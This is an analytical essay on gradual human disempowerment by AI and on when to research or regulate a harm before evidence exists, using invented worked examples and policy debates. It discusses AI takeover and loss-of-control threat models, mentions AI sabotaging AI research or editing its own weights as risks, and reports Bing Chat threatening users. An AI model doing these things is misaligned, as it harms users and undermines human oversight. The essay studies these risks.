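# Acting on AI harms before they appear, and finding evidence of human disempowerment

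## What human disempowerment means and why evidence of it comes late

Human disempowerment is a loss of human agency, the capacity of people, alone or together, to form their own aims and shape what happens by acting on them. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) describe several ways it could happen. AI systems might seize power outright, or a small group of people might use them to take power from everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that requires no seizure of power. People hand work and decisions to AI systems piece by piece, usually for good reasons, until the economy, culture and the state no longer depend on people or answer to them. A loss of that kind would be hard to see while it was happening, which is a problem for anyone who wants concrete evidence before acting.

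In an invented case, an official in a city housing office decides who gets an emergency flat. Three years ago the office bought an AI system that reads each file and recommends a decision. The official still opens every file and signs every decision, and she is still legally the person who decides. In the first months she went against about one recommendation in eight, but this year she has followed them all. Has she lost influence?

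Her signature doesn't show whether she still influences the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or cripple civilisation, allows for a state in which formal authority persists but effective influence is gone. The absence of departures from the system's recommendations doesn't show it either, because it has two possible explanations. The system may have improved, so that she reads the file, reaches her own view and finds that it matches the recommendation. Or she may have stopped reaching a view. To tell these apart, one would need to know what happens when the recommendation is wrong by her own standards: whether she notices, whether she has the time and standing to refuse, and whether her refusal changes anything for the applicant.

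In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research organisation, suggests watching how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority has become. All of these would help in the housing official's case, though none would be conclusive. An override count would completely miss what he calls agenda control, in which the AI does not make the decision but shapes which options people see. If the housing system stops listing places in a certain hostel and the official does not know, she cannot override the omission.

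### The person, the institution and the society

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines autonomy, the capacity for self-rule, as having two parts, authenticity and agency in a narrow sense. Authenticity means having values and motives of one's own rather than ones that come from manipulation or deception. Agency in the narrow sense is the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. "Human agency" in the wide sense used above includes both, because someone who efficiently pursues aims that another party gave her through manipulation has not shaped very much.

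*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, gives the most workable definition of disempowerment for a single person. Under this definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In the paper's example, a resident must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland, or press her into ranking economic need above conservation when she does not really believe that. Or she might see and judge everything correctly but run out of time and let the AI draft a public comment that does not express her position.

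That definition covers disempowerment in a single situation, which a person could recover from by the next day. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) describes a more lasting kind, which he calls incapacitation. People lose the power to build a flourishing life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social ties, and finding meaning. Both kinds happen to individuals, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

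An institution loses agency when its members can no longer, by acting together, set its aims or change its decisions. Besides agenda control, Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon identify two ways this could happen: an organisation automates people out of a decision, or AI systems become in effect members of the group that decides. The housing office could lose agency even if it kept all its staff. This would happen if the AI screened the applications, recommended the outcomes and drafted the replies to appeals, and the staff, even acting together, could not change how it did so.

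At the level of society, Kulveit and colleagues call humans disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for a similar idea, that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. His definition would not cover a world in which one human dictator ruled through obedient machines, because a human would still be making those decisions, even though almost everybody would have lost their agency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores effective human agency between 0 and 1 but acknowledges that this score does not show how influence is spread among people. Any claim that "humanity" has lost or kept control is similarly unclear unless it specifies which humans are meant.

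The levels can also move in opposite directions. Boudreaux told RAND that his own agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations he never thought he could, but he still worries about collective decisions. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state of relative disempowerment in which people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art and spread their knowledge more widely than ever but remain marginal within modern states. So even if everyone in a survey truthfully reported feeling more capable than before, which would be good news for them as individuals, we would learn rather little about society.

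### Adoption, delegation and lost skills

The spread of AI doesn't measure disempowerment, although it is easy to count and most of the harms under discussion depend on it. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. That figure includes people who have gained agency, such as a tenant who uses a chatbot to understand her lease and argue with her landlord.

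Handing over a decision is also different from losing it. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for the sake of their skills, careers and wellbeing, so it would be strange to call them disempowered. Sharma and colleagues likewise treat deference as harmful only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that do not fit the person. The housing official might have checked several hundred routine files, found the system reliable and decided to spend her attention on the hard ones. She has delegated the routine files if she could take them back next month and decide them competently, but "delegated" fits less well if she could not.

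That last condition relates to deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who loses the ability to steer by the stars but gains satellite navigation. Her behaviour has changed, but she still knows where she is and can go where she wants, so they see no loss of empowerment. In their view, deskilling disempowers people only when the lost skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what they value, or acting on those values.

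The example is a good one, but it assumes the satellites work. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Margaret Mitchell, a research scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised the possibility that people who no longer practise a skill come to rely on the system that has it, leaving nobody who can fix the problem when something goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person and deliberately exclude her underlying capacities, which are Mitchell's concern. The navigator is therefore not disempowered by their definition but is vulnerable by Mitchell's standard, and nothing observable changes until the signal fails.

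### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues claim that economies, states and cultures broadly produce outcomes that people want, though imperfectly and with terrible exceptions. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people in order to run, and this need, they argue, explains much of why the outcomes suit people. The need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a large society that could run without people.

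They give the example of a cup of coffee, which people in rich countries can reliably buy because they have money, mainly from paid work. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of economic output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments also depend on people, for taxes, soldiers and clerks. Even a totalitarian government needs people in its security forces, and they can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and Kulveit told CBS News that they tend to be authoritarian for that reason. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, because practices that badly damaged a community tended to disappear along with it.

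The next step in the argument is that AI weakens the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work at once, which would leave them little to move on to. A firm that insisted on human review would be slower and more expensive than its rivals. CBS News describes a hypothetical hammer factory owner who has known her workers' families for years and wants to keep the workers, but a competitor buys robots and sells cheaper hammers. Once machines do most of the work, wages pay for a smaller share of what the economy produces, and taxes on AI profits can replace taxes on people. A government then has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content.

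The final step links the three systems. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems has no built-in preference for human interests, so we can't count on the state to restrain the economy or on public opinion to restrain the state. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. Remedies may also move the problem from one system to another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people can eat, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to represent them. In the more extreme scenarios, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside an economy that looks rich. They think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, even if no AI system ever seeks power or disobeys an instruction.

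This is a hypothesis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued for it in *Position*, a position paper at a machine-learning conference, using historical analogies and economic reasoning as evidence. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, challenges the paper's opening claim by asking when humans were ever in control. A weaker form of that claim can still hold, since a society can lose influence that was only ever partial. A commenter in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, could not tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubt that everyone would get an AI aligned to them, or think people would lose out even if everyone had one. The paper's answer seems to be that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does exactly what its owner specified. It does not really show that this would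 happen if everyone had a capable and loyal representative.

The weakest step, though, is the mutual reinforcement. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the feedback in this scenario runs only towards more disempowerment, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies contain unions, churches, political parties and frightened voters, and people react to what they expect a technology to do, sometimes before it has done anything. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. But their answer is "not necessarily", which is much weaker than "probably not". They cite the tobacco industry, which distorted both policy and culture for decades, but many governments restricted smoking anyway.

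Jedlička shows that opposition is likely, but not that it would be strong enough. Whether it would be seems to depend largely on timing. Strikes, votes and protests have force while employers and governments still need the people behind them, so people would have to notice their disempowerment and resist it before that need had faded very far.

### What the evidence lacks

Bengio and colleagues call this problem for policymakers the evidence dilemma. "Acting with limited evidence might lead to ineffective or even harmful policies", they write, while "waiting for stronger evidence could leave society vulnerable to various risks". They are describing general-purpose AI as a whole, where systems change quickly and evidence about them arrives slowly. The evidence gaps they list for human autonomy are unusually basic.

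Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy when people interact with AI, so two studies of it may measure different things. Outside researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots and AI companions. Even Sharma and colleagues, who had inside access to 1.5 million Claude conversations, could only look at single transcripts for privacy reasons, so they could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. Long-term studies are scarce because people's habits of using AI are new, although a few early ones have begun to appear. With so few, it is difficult to tell a passing adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how someone makes decisions.

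The remaining gap in the evidence concerns whole societies. Small losses of individual autonomy could add up across economic and political systems and cross some threshold, but Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say that empirical methods to detect or measure them are lacking. A critic can fairly say that nobody has shown an effect on society as a whole, but existing methods could not have shown one.

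### Why the evidence lags

Money and better access to data will close some of these gaps. Others exist because each step in the process tends to look sensible, and often is. Boudreaux told RAND that every decision to delegate might make perfect sense, and that the loss could feel like a convenience or a relief. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, see the process as dangerous because no single change appears catastrophic. An auditor who examined the housing office's purchase of its system and its later decision to let the system draft replies to appeals might rightly approve both. Any harm would come from the combined effect of such decisions, which nobody had the job of approving.

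Under relative disempowerment, economic output rises, services get faster, and crime may even fall. A government that looked for signs of trouble in these usual measures would be reassured.

To show that the AI system changed the official's judgement, a researcher would want to compare the official with similar officials who never had it. Today that is possible, since one city can install a system a year before its neighbour. Finding a comparison for a whole society is much harder. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of the societal systems in question have no external reference points to measure against. Their account also implies that such reference points would disappear as AI spread. Firms that hold back lose business to firms that do not. Students and employers stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so even people who have never used AI are no longer an unaffected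 comparison group. For now, researchers can partly make up for this by comparing countries. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries and probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But those countries also differ in wealth, schooling and government, and the contrast will fade if adoption evens out.

Late evidence matters more if the loss is hard to undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Boudreaux suggests that people could lose those means because they might no longer have the expertise to take decisions back, and because AI systems embedded in many organisations at once would be costly and complicated to remove. People would also need some of the same skills to notice the change in the first place.

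Some of the missing evidence is lost if no one records it in time. The most useful comparison for the housing official is with her own decisions before the system arrived, which is possible only if someone recorded how she reached them. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. These also need early measurements, because a decline that happened before measurement began won't show up in the data.

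## The decision argument for studying a harm before it appears

Someone has to pay for early measurements of human influence before anyone knows whether that influence will fall, so the money may be wasted. Anyone who faces a possible harm can make two mistakes. They can act on a false alarm, a warning of a harm that was not real or not serious. The loss is then the resources spent on the action and any benefits people went without because of it. Or they can miss a real harm, and the loss is the part of the damage that earlier action would have prevented. The two losses are rarely equal, so deciding whether to act requires comparing their sizes as well as the likelihood of each mistake.

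### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A harm has a 10% chance of being real and would then cost 100, in whatever unit one likes, if nobody did anything about it. A government can impose a restriction that costs 4 and, if it starts now, averts 80% of the loss. The government pays the 4 in every case, and in the one case in ten where the harm is real, society still loses 20. The expected cost, meaning the average over many situations like this one, is

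4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.

If the government waits for proof, it pays for the restriction only when the harm is real. But a late restriction averts only 30% of the loss, so society loses the other 70:

0.1 × (4 + 70) = 7.4.

Acting now is the better choice here, even though nine times out of ten it will turn out to have been unnecessary. A false alarm wastes 4, while missing the harm means a cost of 74 in place of 24, a difference of 50. The false alarm is nine times as likely, which brings the two much closer together: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 against 0.1 × 50 = 5. In general, acting now beats waiting when

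(1 − p) × C < p × L × (E − W),

where p is the chance that the harm is real, C the cost of the restriction, L the loss, and E and W the shares of the loss that early and late action avert. The left side is the expected waste on false alarms, and the right side is the expected extra damage from starting late.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Waiting becomes the better choice if late action averts more than 44% of the loss. At 60%, waiting would cost 0.1 × (4 + 40) = 4.4. A more expensive restriction also favours waiting. If the restriction cost 10, the total expected cost would be 12 for acting now and 8 for waiting. So two people can agree on the harm's likelihood and severity and on the restriction's cost, but still disagree about acting now because one expects late action to avert more of the loss.

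For gradual disempowerment, the effectiveness of late action may matter more than any other number in the calculation. Boudreaux's worry that people could lose the expertise to take decisions back amounts to saying that late action would not be very effective. The example also makes waiting look better than it may be, because it assumes that proof of a real harm always arrives. If proof never came, waiting would lead to the same loss of 10 as doing nothing.

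### Why research needs weaker evidence than restriction

The government could also pay for research. Suppose this costs 0.5 and raises the share of the loss that late action averts from 30% to 60%, perhaps by finding out which remedies work. The government then waits for proof, but acts better prepared when proof comes:

0.5 + 0.1 × (4 + 40) = 4.9.

That is cheaper than restricting now (6) or waiting unprepared (7.4). The ranking changes with the probability of the harm:

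| Chance that the harm is real | Restrict now | Wait unprepared | Research, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 8 | 14.8 | 9.3 |

Research is better than simply waiting once the chance of harm passes about 1.7%. Restriction becomes the best of the three options only above about 14.6%. Between those figures, the evidence justifies studying the harm but not restricting anything, so someone can consistently support the study and oppose the restriction.

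In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) suggests a similar scale without the arithmetic. Weak evidence of harm might support only further research, stronger evidence might support telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might support controls. Monitoring belongs near the bottom of this scale because it is usually cheap and because even a government that plans to wait for proof needs someone to look for it.

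### How research can fail to pay

The example assumed that research doubles the effectiveness of late action from 30% to 60%. If the research might fail and leave effectiveness at 30%, it needs more than a one-in-six chance of success to be better than waiting without research, and about a 63% chance to be better than restricting at once. It also has to change what somebody later does. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to deploy AI now, wait, or run a small pilot. In that model, the pilot has value only because it improves the later deployment. Likewise, a study of disempowerment that nobody could use in designing a remedy would cost 0.5 and have no benefit, at least in this calculation.

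Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection a month of AI safety research provides. Gan models a different harm, an irreversible loss of control to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, but the model illustrates how much the success of research can depend on this number. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year, which leaves 30 months in all. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to meet the ceiling. If research is only half that productive, the laboratory needs more than 34 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises. The inputs come from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so these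 figures shouldn't be taken as real-world estimates.

Later research is sometimes more useful than earlier research. In Gan's model, it may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date, though delay leaves people unprotected in the meantime. This argument for waiting seems reasonable for studies of how people use today's chatbots, which may reveal little about systems that work for days without supervision. It is much weaker for records of how people made decisions before AI arrived, because nobody can collect those afterwards.

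Research also uses people and money. Half a unit spent on disempowerment could instead go to, for example, AI-assisted fraud, which is already happening and where it might avert more harm. A research programme can also focus attention on the wrong harm. Sunstein describes how people worry about the risks that come most easily to mind, so that air travel causes far more public concern than heat waves. Regulators could be affected in the same way. After ten years of papers on how often officials override an AI system, they might overlook agenda control.

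Justifying research still takes weaker evidence than justifying restriction, but a research proposal needs to explain what people could do with the results.

### Knowledge comes early or control does

The example assumed that late action does worse than early action. In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave a general reason to expect this. Genus and Stirling quote his statement of the problem in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

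A technology gets harder to control partly because people arrange their lives and institutions around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in keeping the technology then form and obstruct attempts to control it. In the invented housing office, these groups might include the supplier, the managers who have already spent the savings, and applicants who like getting an answer in a day.

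Collingridge did not conclude that there is no good time to act, though a strict reading of the dilemma implies it. Since people were going to make mistakes anyway, he looked for ways to make them easier to correct. He favoured technologies with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. Long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all raise that cost, and he found these features in nuclear power and the American space shuttle. A system of many small units is easier to change, though it may lose economies of scale.

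The housing office could follow this advice without settling whether its AI system is harmful. It could have staff decide one file in twenty without the system, so that they keep the skill, and sign a contract it can end at a month's notice. Both measures would cost something, but they would make late action more effective, as the research in the worked example was supposed to, without depending on a research result.

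Collingridge said less about who should choose which options to keep open. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could influence more powerful parties. That is a serious gap if the harm is itself a loss of influence.

### Irreversibility on both sides

Economists can estimate the value of keeping an option open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers land development that can't be undone when nobody yet knows what the land would be worth if left alone.

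In another invented example, building on a valley earns 10 today or 9 next year. Left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either 16 or nothing, with equal chances, and next year we will learn which. If we had to make a final choice today, we would build, because the wild valley is worth only 8 on average. But if we wait, we can keep the valley wild if it is worth 16, or build and earn 9 if it is worth nothing. That averages 12.5, so waiting is better than building today. Waiting is better because we learn what the wild valley is worth while we can still choose whether to build, and this holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

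Similarly, if handing a public service over to AI systems is hard to reverse, and we expect to learn more about the effects, there is some value in waiting. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis that this value exists only if there is an opportunity to learn. If we learned nothing new about the valley next year, we would have given up 1 for nothing. The example also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions change when people can develop land gradually, which is how offices and companies mostly adopt AI.

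Restrictions can be irreversible too. The OECD account notes that the costs of a policy may be as hard to recover as the thing the policy protects, for instance when it requires equipment with only one use. A rule about AI can create an agency, a compliance industry and a few large companies that can afford to comply and prefer that their smaller rivals can't. All of them then have reasons to defend the rule, just as entrenched interests around a technology make it hard to control.

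Some forgone benefits also can't be recovered. If a rule delays a medical AI system that works, repealing the rule later does nothing for the patients who died in the meantime. In the first worked example, a false alarm carried a loss of 4. If the restriction were so hard to repeal that this loss exceeded about 5.6, waiting unprepared would be better than acting now, with every other number unchanged.

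A restriction can also slow down learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of regulation, separates what people learn by using a technology from what they learn as time passes. Using the technology risks expanding something dangerous that nobody can scale back, while waiting delays the gains. Arrow and Fisher's argument works best when people can learn the answer just by waiting. But much of what we want to know about disempowerment concerns how people behave after years of relying on AI, and a complete ban would leave nobody to observe. We would probably learn more from a small, closely observed deployment that the office can reverse than from either a ban or unlimited use. Lawmakers could make the restriction reversible too, by having it lapse unless they renew it.

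### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a well-known rule in environmental law for acting before the evidence is complete. It has many versions. Under the weak one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts this version and calls it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything.

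The usual example of a strong form of the precautionary principle is SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, which scientists, officials and activists agreed on at a meeting in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, who must justify it before it goes ahead. The weak form only rules out using doubt as an excuse for inaction.

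Sunstein objects that the strong form gives no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. Strict testing of new medicines protects people from bad drugs but keeps good ones from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. If a possible harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. It seems to give an answer only because people consider one risk and overlook the others. Similarly, a city that banned the AI housing system to protect its officials' judgement might leave families waiting longer for an emergency flat, and those families would lose some control over their own lives.

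Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has attacked an extreme version of the principle, which requires regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. In Sachs's version, a serious threat creates a presumption in favour of regulation, which the activity's proponent can overcome by showing that the risk is acceptable. Legislators decide what counts as acceptable, and they may choose a cost-benefit test.

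Much of American law already works this way. A pesticide maker must supply more than 100 studies and tests before selling its product, and doctors need a licence even though licensing leaves some places short of doctors. Nobody finds these systems paralysing. Sachs sees more danger of paralysis in making the regulator justify each restriction. The American chemicals law of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, made the regulator weigh the costs and benefits of every restriction and of the milder alternatives, and the regulator could not even get asbestos off the market.

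Sachs is right that shifting the burden of proof need not mean demanding zero risk, but his examples work because the applicant can do something to meet the burden. A drug company can run a trial. The supplier of the housing system could show that its recommendations are accurate, and perhaps that officials still catch its mistakes. But neither the supplier nor anyone else can currently show that thousands of such systems, bought by thousands of offices, will leave the public with enough influence over the state. A law that demanded this proof would in effect ban the systems, without anyone having openly chosen to ban them.

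Sachs allows milder defaults than a ban, such as warnings or partial limits, which apply until the applicant has made its case. These look more workable for a slow, widespread harm. For example, a city might require its suppliers to keep records of how officials decide, or to provide a way to run the service without the AI.

### When nobody knows the probability

The worked example began with a 10% chance of harm. Such a figure cannot be estimated from past cases, the way an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire, because there is no record of societies losing their influence to AI.

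A rough range for the probability is sometimes enough to make the decision. With the numbers used above, research is the best of the three options for any probability between about 1.7% and 14.6%, so people who put the chance at 3% and at 12% can support the same research programme. If they put it at 1% and at 30%, the calculation favours a different option for each and can't settle their disagreement.

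Sachs thinks the strong precautionary principle is most useful when there is credible evidence of a serious risk but no way to assign it a probability. *Technology Speed Limits* instead looks for the policy that does best in the worst case. In its model, that policy is a cap on how fast a technology may grow, adjusted as people learn more. The regulator doesn't need to know how companies learn about the danger or what they want. But somebody still has to decide which worst cases are plausible enough to count and how to measure the growth of something like delegation to AI.

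Very large losses raise a different problem. Sunstein accepts that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. He also thinks a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance of harm makes no sense unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. The permanent disempowerment of humanity would be truly catastrophic, so his exception applies to it.

If the loss in the worked example is 100 million instead of 100 and the chance of harm is one in a million, the expected loss is 24 from restricting now and 70 from waiting unprepared, so restricting is better. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected loss is 4.2 from restricting and 0.7 from waiting, so waiting is better. The decision depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can tell apart. There may also be a tiny chance that the restriction itself leads to catastrophe, perhaps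 by handing the technology to a government that would use it to rule everyone else. With losses this large, that possibility could reverse the answer again.

The sum is of little help at that point. People can still argue about whether each step towards the harm is plausible, and whether they could take some reversible action in the meantime that needs few resources.

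## How researchers and policy scholars divide over early action

Most researchers and policy scholars who write about AI risk agree that some work should begin before anyone has proved a harm. They disagree about which harms justify early work and whether it should be research, disclosure rules for companies, or limits on what companies may build.

### Google DeepMind's rule for sorting risks

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean, roughly, AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They write that premature rules often backfire, and point out that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For most risks they recommend a strategy called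 "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and then tightens safety measures against those that occur.

They reject this strategy for severe harms, meaning incidents bad enough to significantly harm humanity, because nobody can wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it. They cite the precedent of the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

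Because of the evidence dilemma, however, Shah and colleagues prepare now for only some severe harms. They propose research and safety measures straight away if they can foresee how AI systems, developed roughly as they are now, would acquire the capabilities behind a risk. Otherwise, they defer the risk until more is known about those capabilities. The risks they address now include AI helping hackers attack infrastructure and AI sabotaging the AI research it carries out. They defer most risks from superintelligence, as well as the risk of an AI system editing its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Deferring a risk saves effort, and safety measures are much easier to design once people know how the capability will arise.

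Deferring a risk is safe only if researchers will foresee the capability that creates it. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Their approach can handle surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. As evidence for the assumption, they cite a study that predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Performance on single tasks is less predictable, but they found only a few cases in which it jumped from the level of guessing to more than 90% correct.

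However, the assumption is that progress is smooth relative to inputs such as research effort, not relative to time. If AI systems take over AI research, that effort could grow so quickly that even smooth progress takes only months. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that AI could speed up safety research as well. That is plausible for experiments that run on computers, but less convincing for remedies that depend on legislators, courts or housing officials, who will probably not speed up at the same rate.

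Shah and colleagues leave gradual disempowerment out of the sorting because they class it as a structural risk, a harm that arises when many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. The paper excludes structural risks because each needs its own approach and often new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. The exclusion doesn't mean that they think the harm is unlikely.

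The paper's definition of severe harm would make gradual disempowerment hard to include anyway, because it covers incidents and excludes harms that happen regularly, such as fatal car crashes. Gradual disempowerment would consist of regular events, like a housing official signing one more recommendation she hasn't really considered. A developer can reasonably say that it cannot redesign the housing office. If all developers say so, somebody else has to take on the problem, and the paper leaves open who.

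### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell worry that demanding strong evidence before regulating can stop anyone from collecting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to share it. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it. A regulator who wanted evidence of harm before requiring such reports could wait a very long time.

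Casper and colleagues also think that the available evidence is biased. Researchers study what they can measure, and most effects of AI on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. And much of the money for AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect.

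Casper and colleagues compare the debate over AI with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the American Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these statements without names beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI safety bill, and invite the reader to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green's view that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green ran research at British American Tobacco and helped it delay action before he turned against the company.

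The comparison with tobacco and climate change shows that companies can misuse a call for evidence, but not that people who want more evidence about AI are wrong. By 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking kills, whereas nobody has similar evidence about a society losing its influence to AI. The comparison also includes only warnings that were right, and a fair test would also include some that were wrong.

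Casper and colleagues make proposals that don't depend on the comparison being exact. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone the ban, but that it is a reason to require the label, because the label produces information.

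They list 15 goals of the second sort. For example, governments would set up institutes to study AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced systems, let outsiders assess the risks, report on how people use the systems after release, and disclose serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so careless paperwork would become a liability. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, and Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute.

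Critics may say that these rules are burdensome and will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to meet the most demanding goals, and that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy will have worked as intended. This reply is strong for large AI developers. But almost all 15 goals concern developers and their models, while much of the evidence on disempowerment is held by the organisations that use those models. A developer can report how many housing offices bought its system, but not whether the officials there still form their own views. Extending the rules to thousands of small offices would cost much more, and Casper and colleagues would need new arguments to show that the burdens are light.

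One article that Casper and colleagues criticise is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who want governments to have strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments. Casper and colleagues find the article's proposals too vague to act on, and fault five of its authors for not disclosing their ties to AI companies.

The two groups agree on more than this quarrel suggests. Bommasani and colleagues have since acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited scientific uncertainty, and they now want policy to speed up how evidence is produced. They say, for instance, that governments should make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and should protect outside researchers from bans and lawsuits when they test AI systems in good faith. Casper and colleagues could support most of these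 proposals.

Researchers and policy scholars still disagree about how much proof a stronger rule requires. Bommasani and colleagues recommend focusing on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already poses. This is a sensible way to judge whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon more than a search engine would. But if it were applied to each office's purchase of AI separately, it would miss gradual disempowerment, which would come from many such purchases together.

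### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of Bommasani's co-authors, set out a broader position with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution did. But they argue that organisations adopt a technology for important decisions only after it has proved itself on less important ones. In a set of slides of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades.

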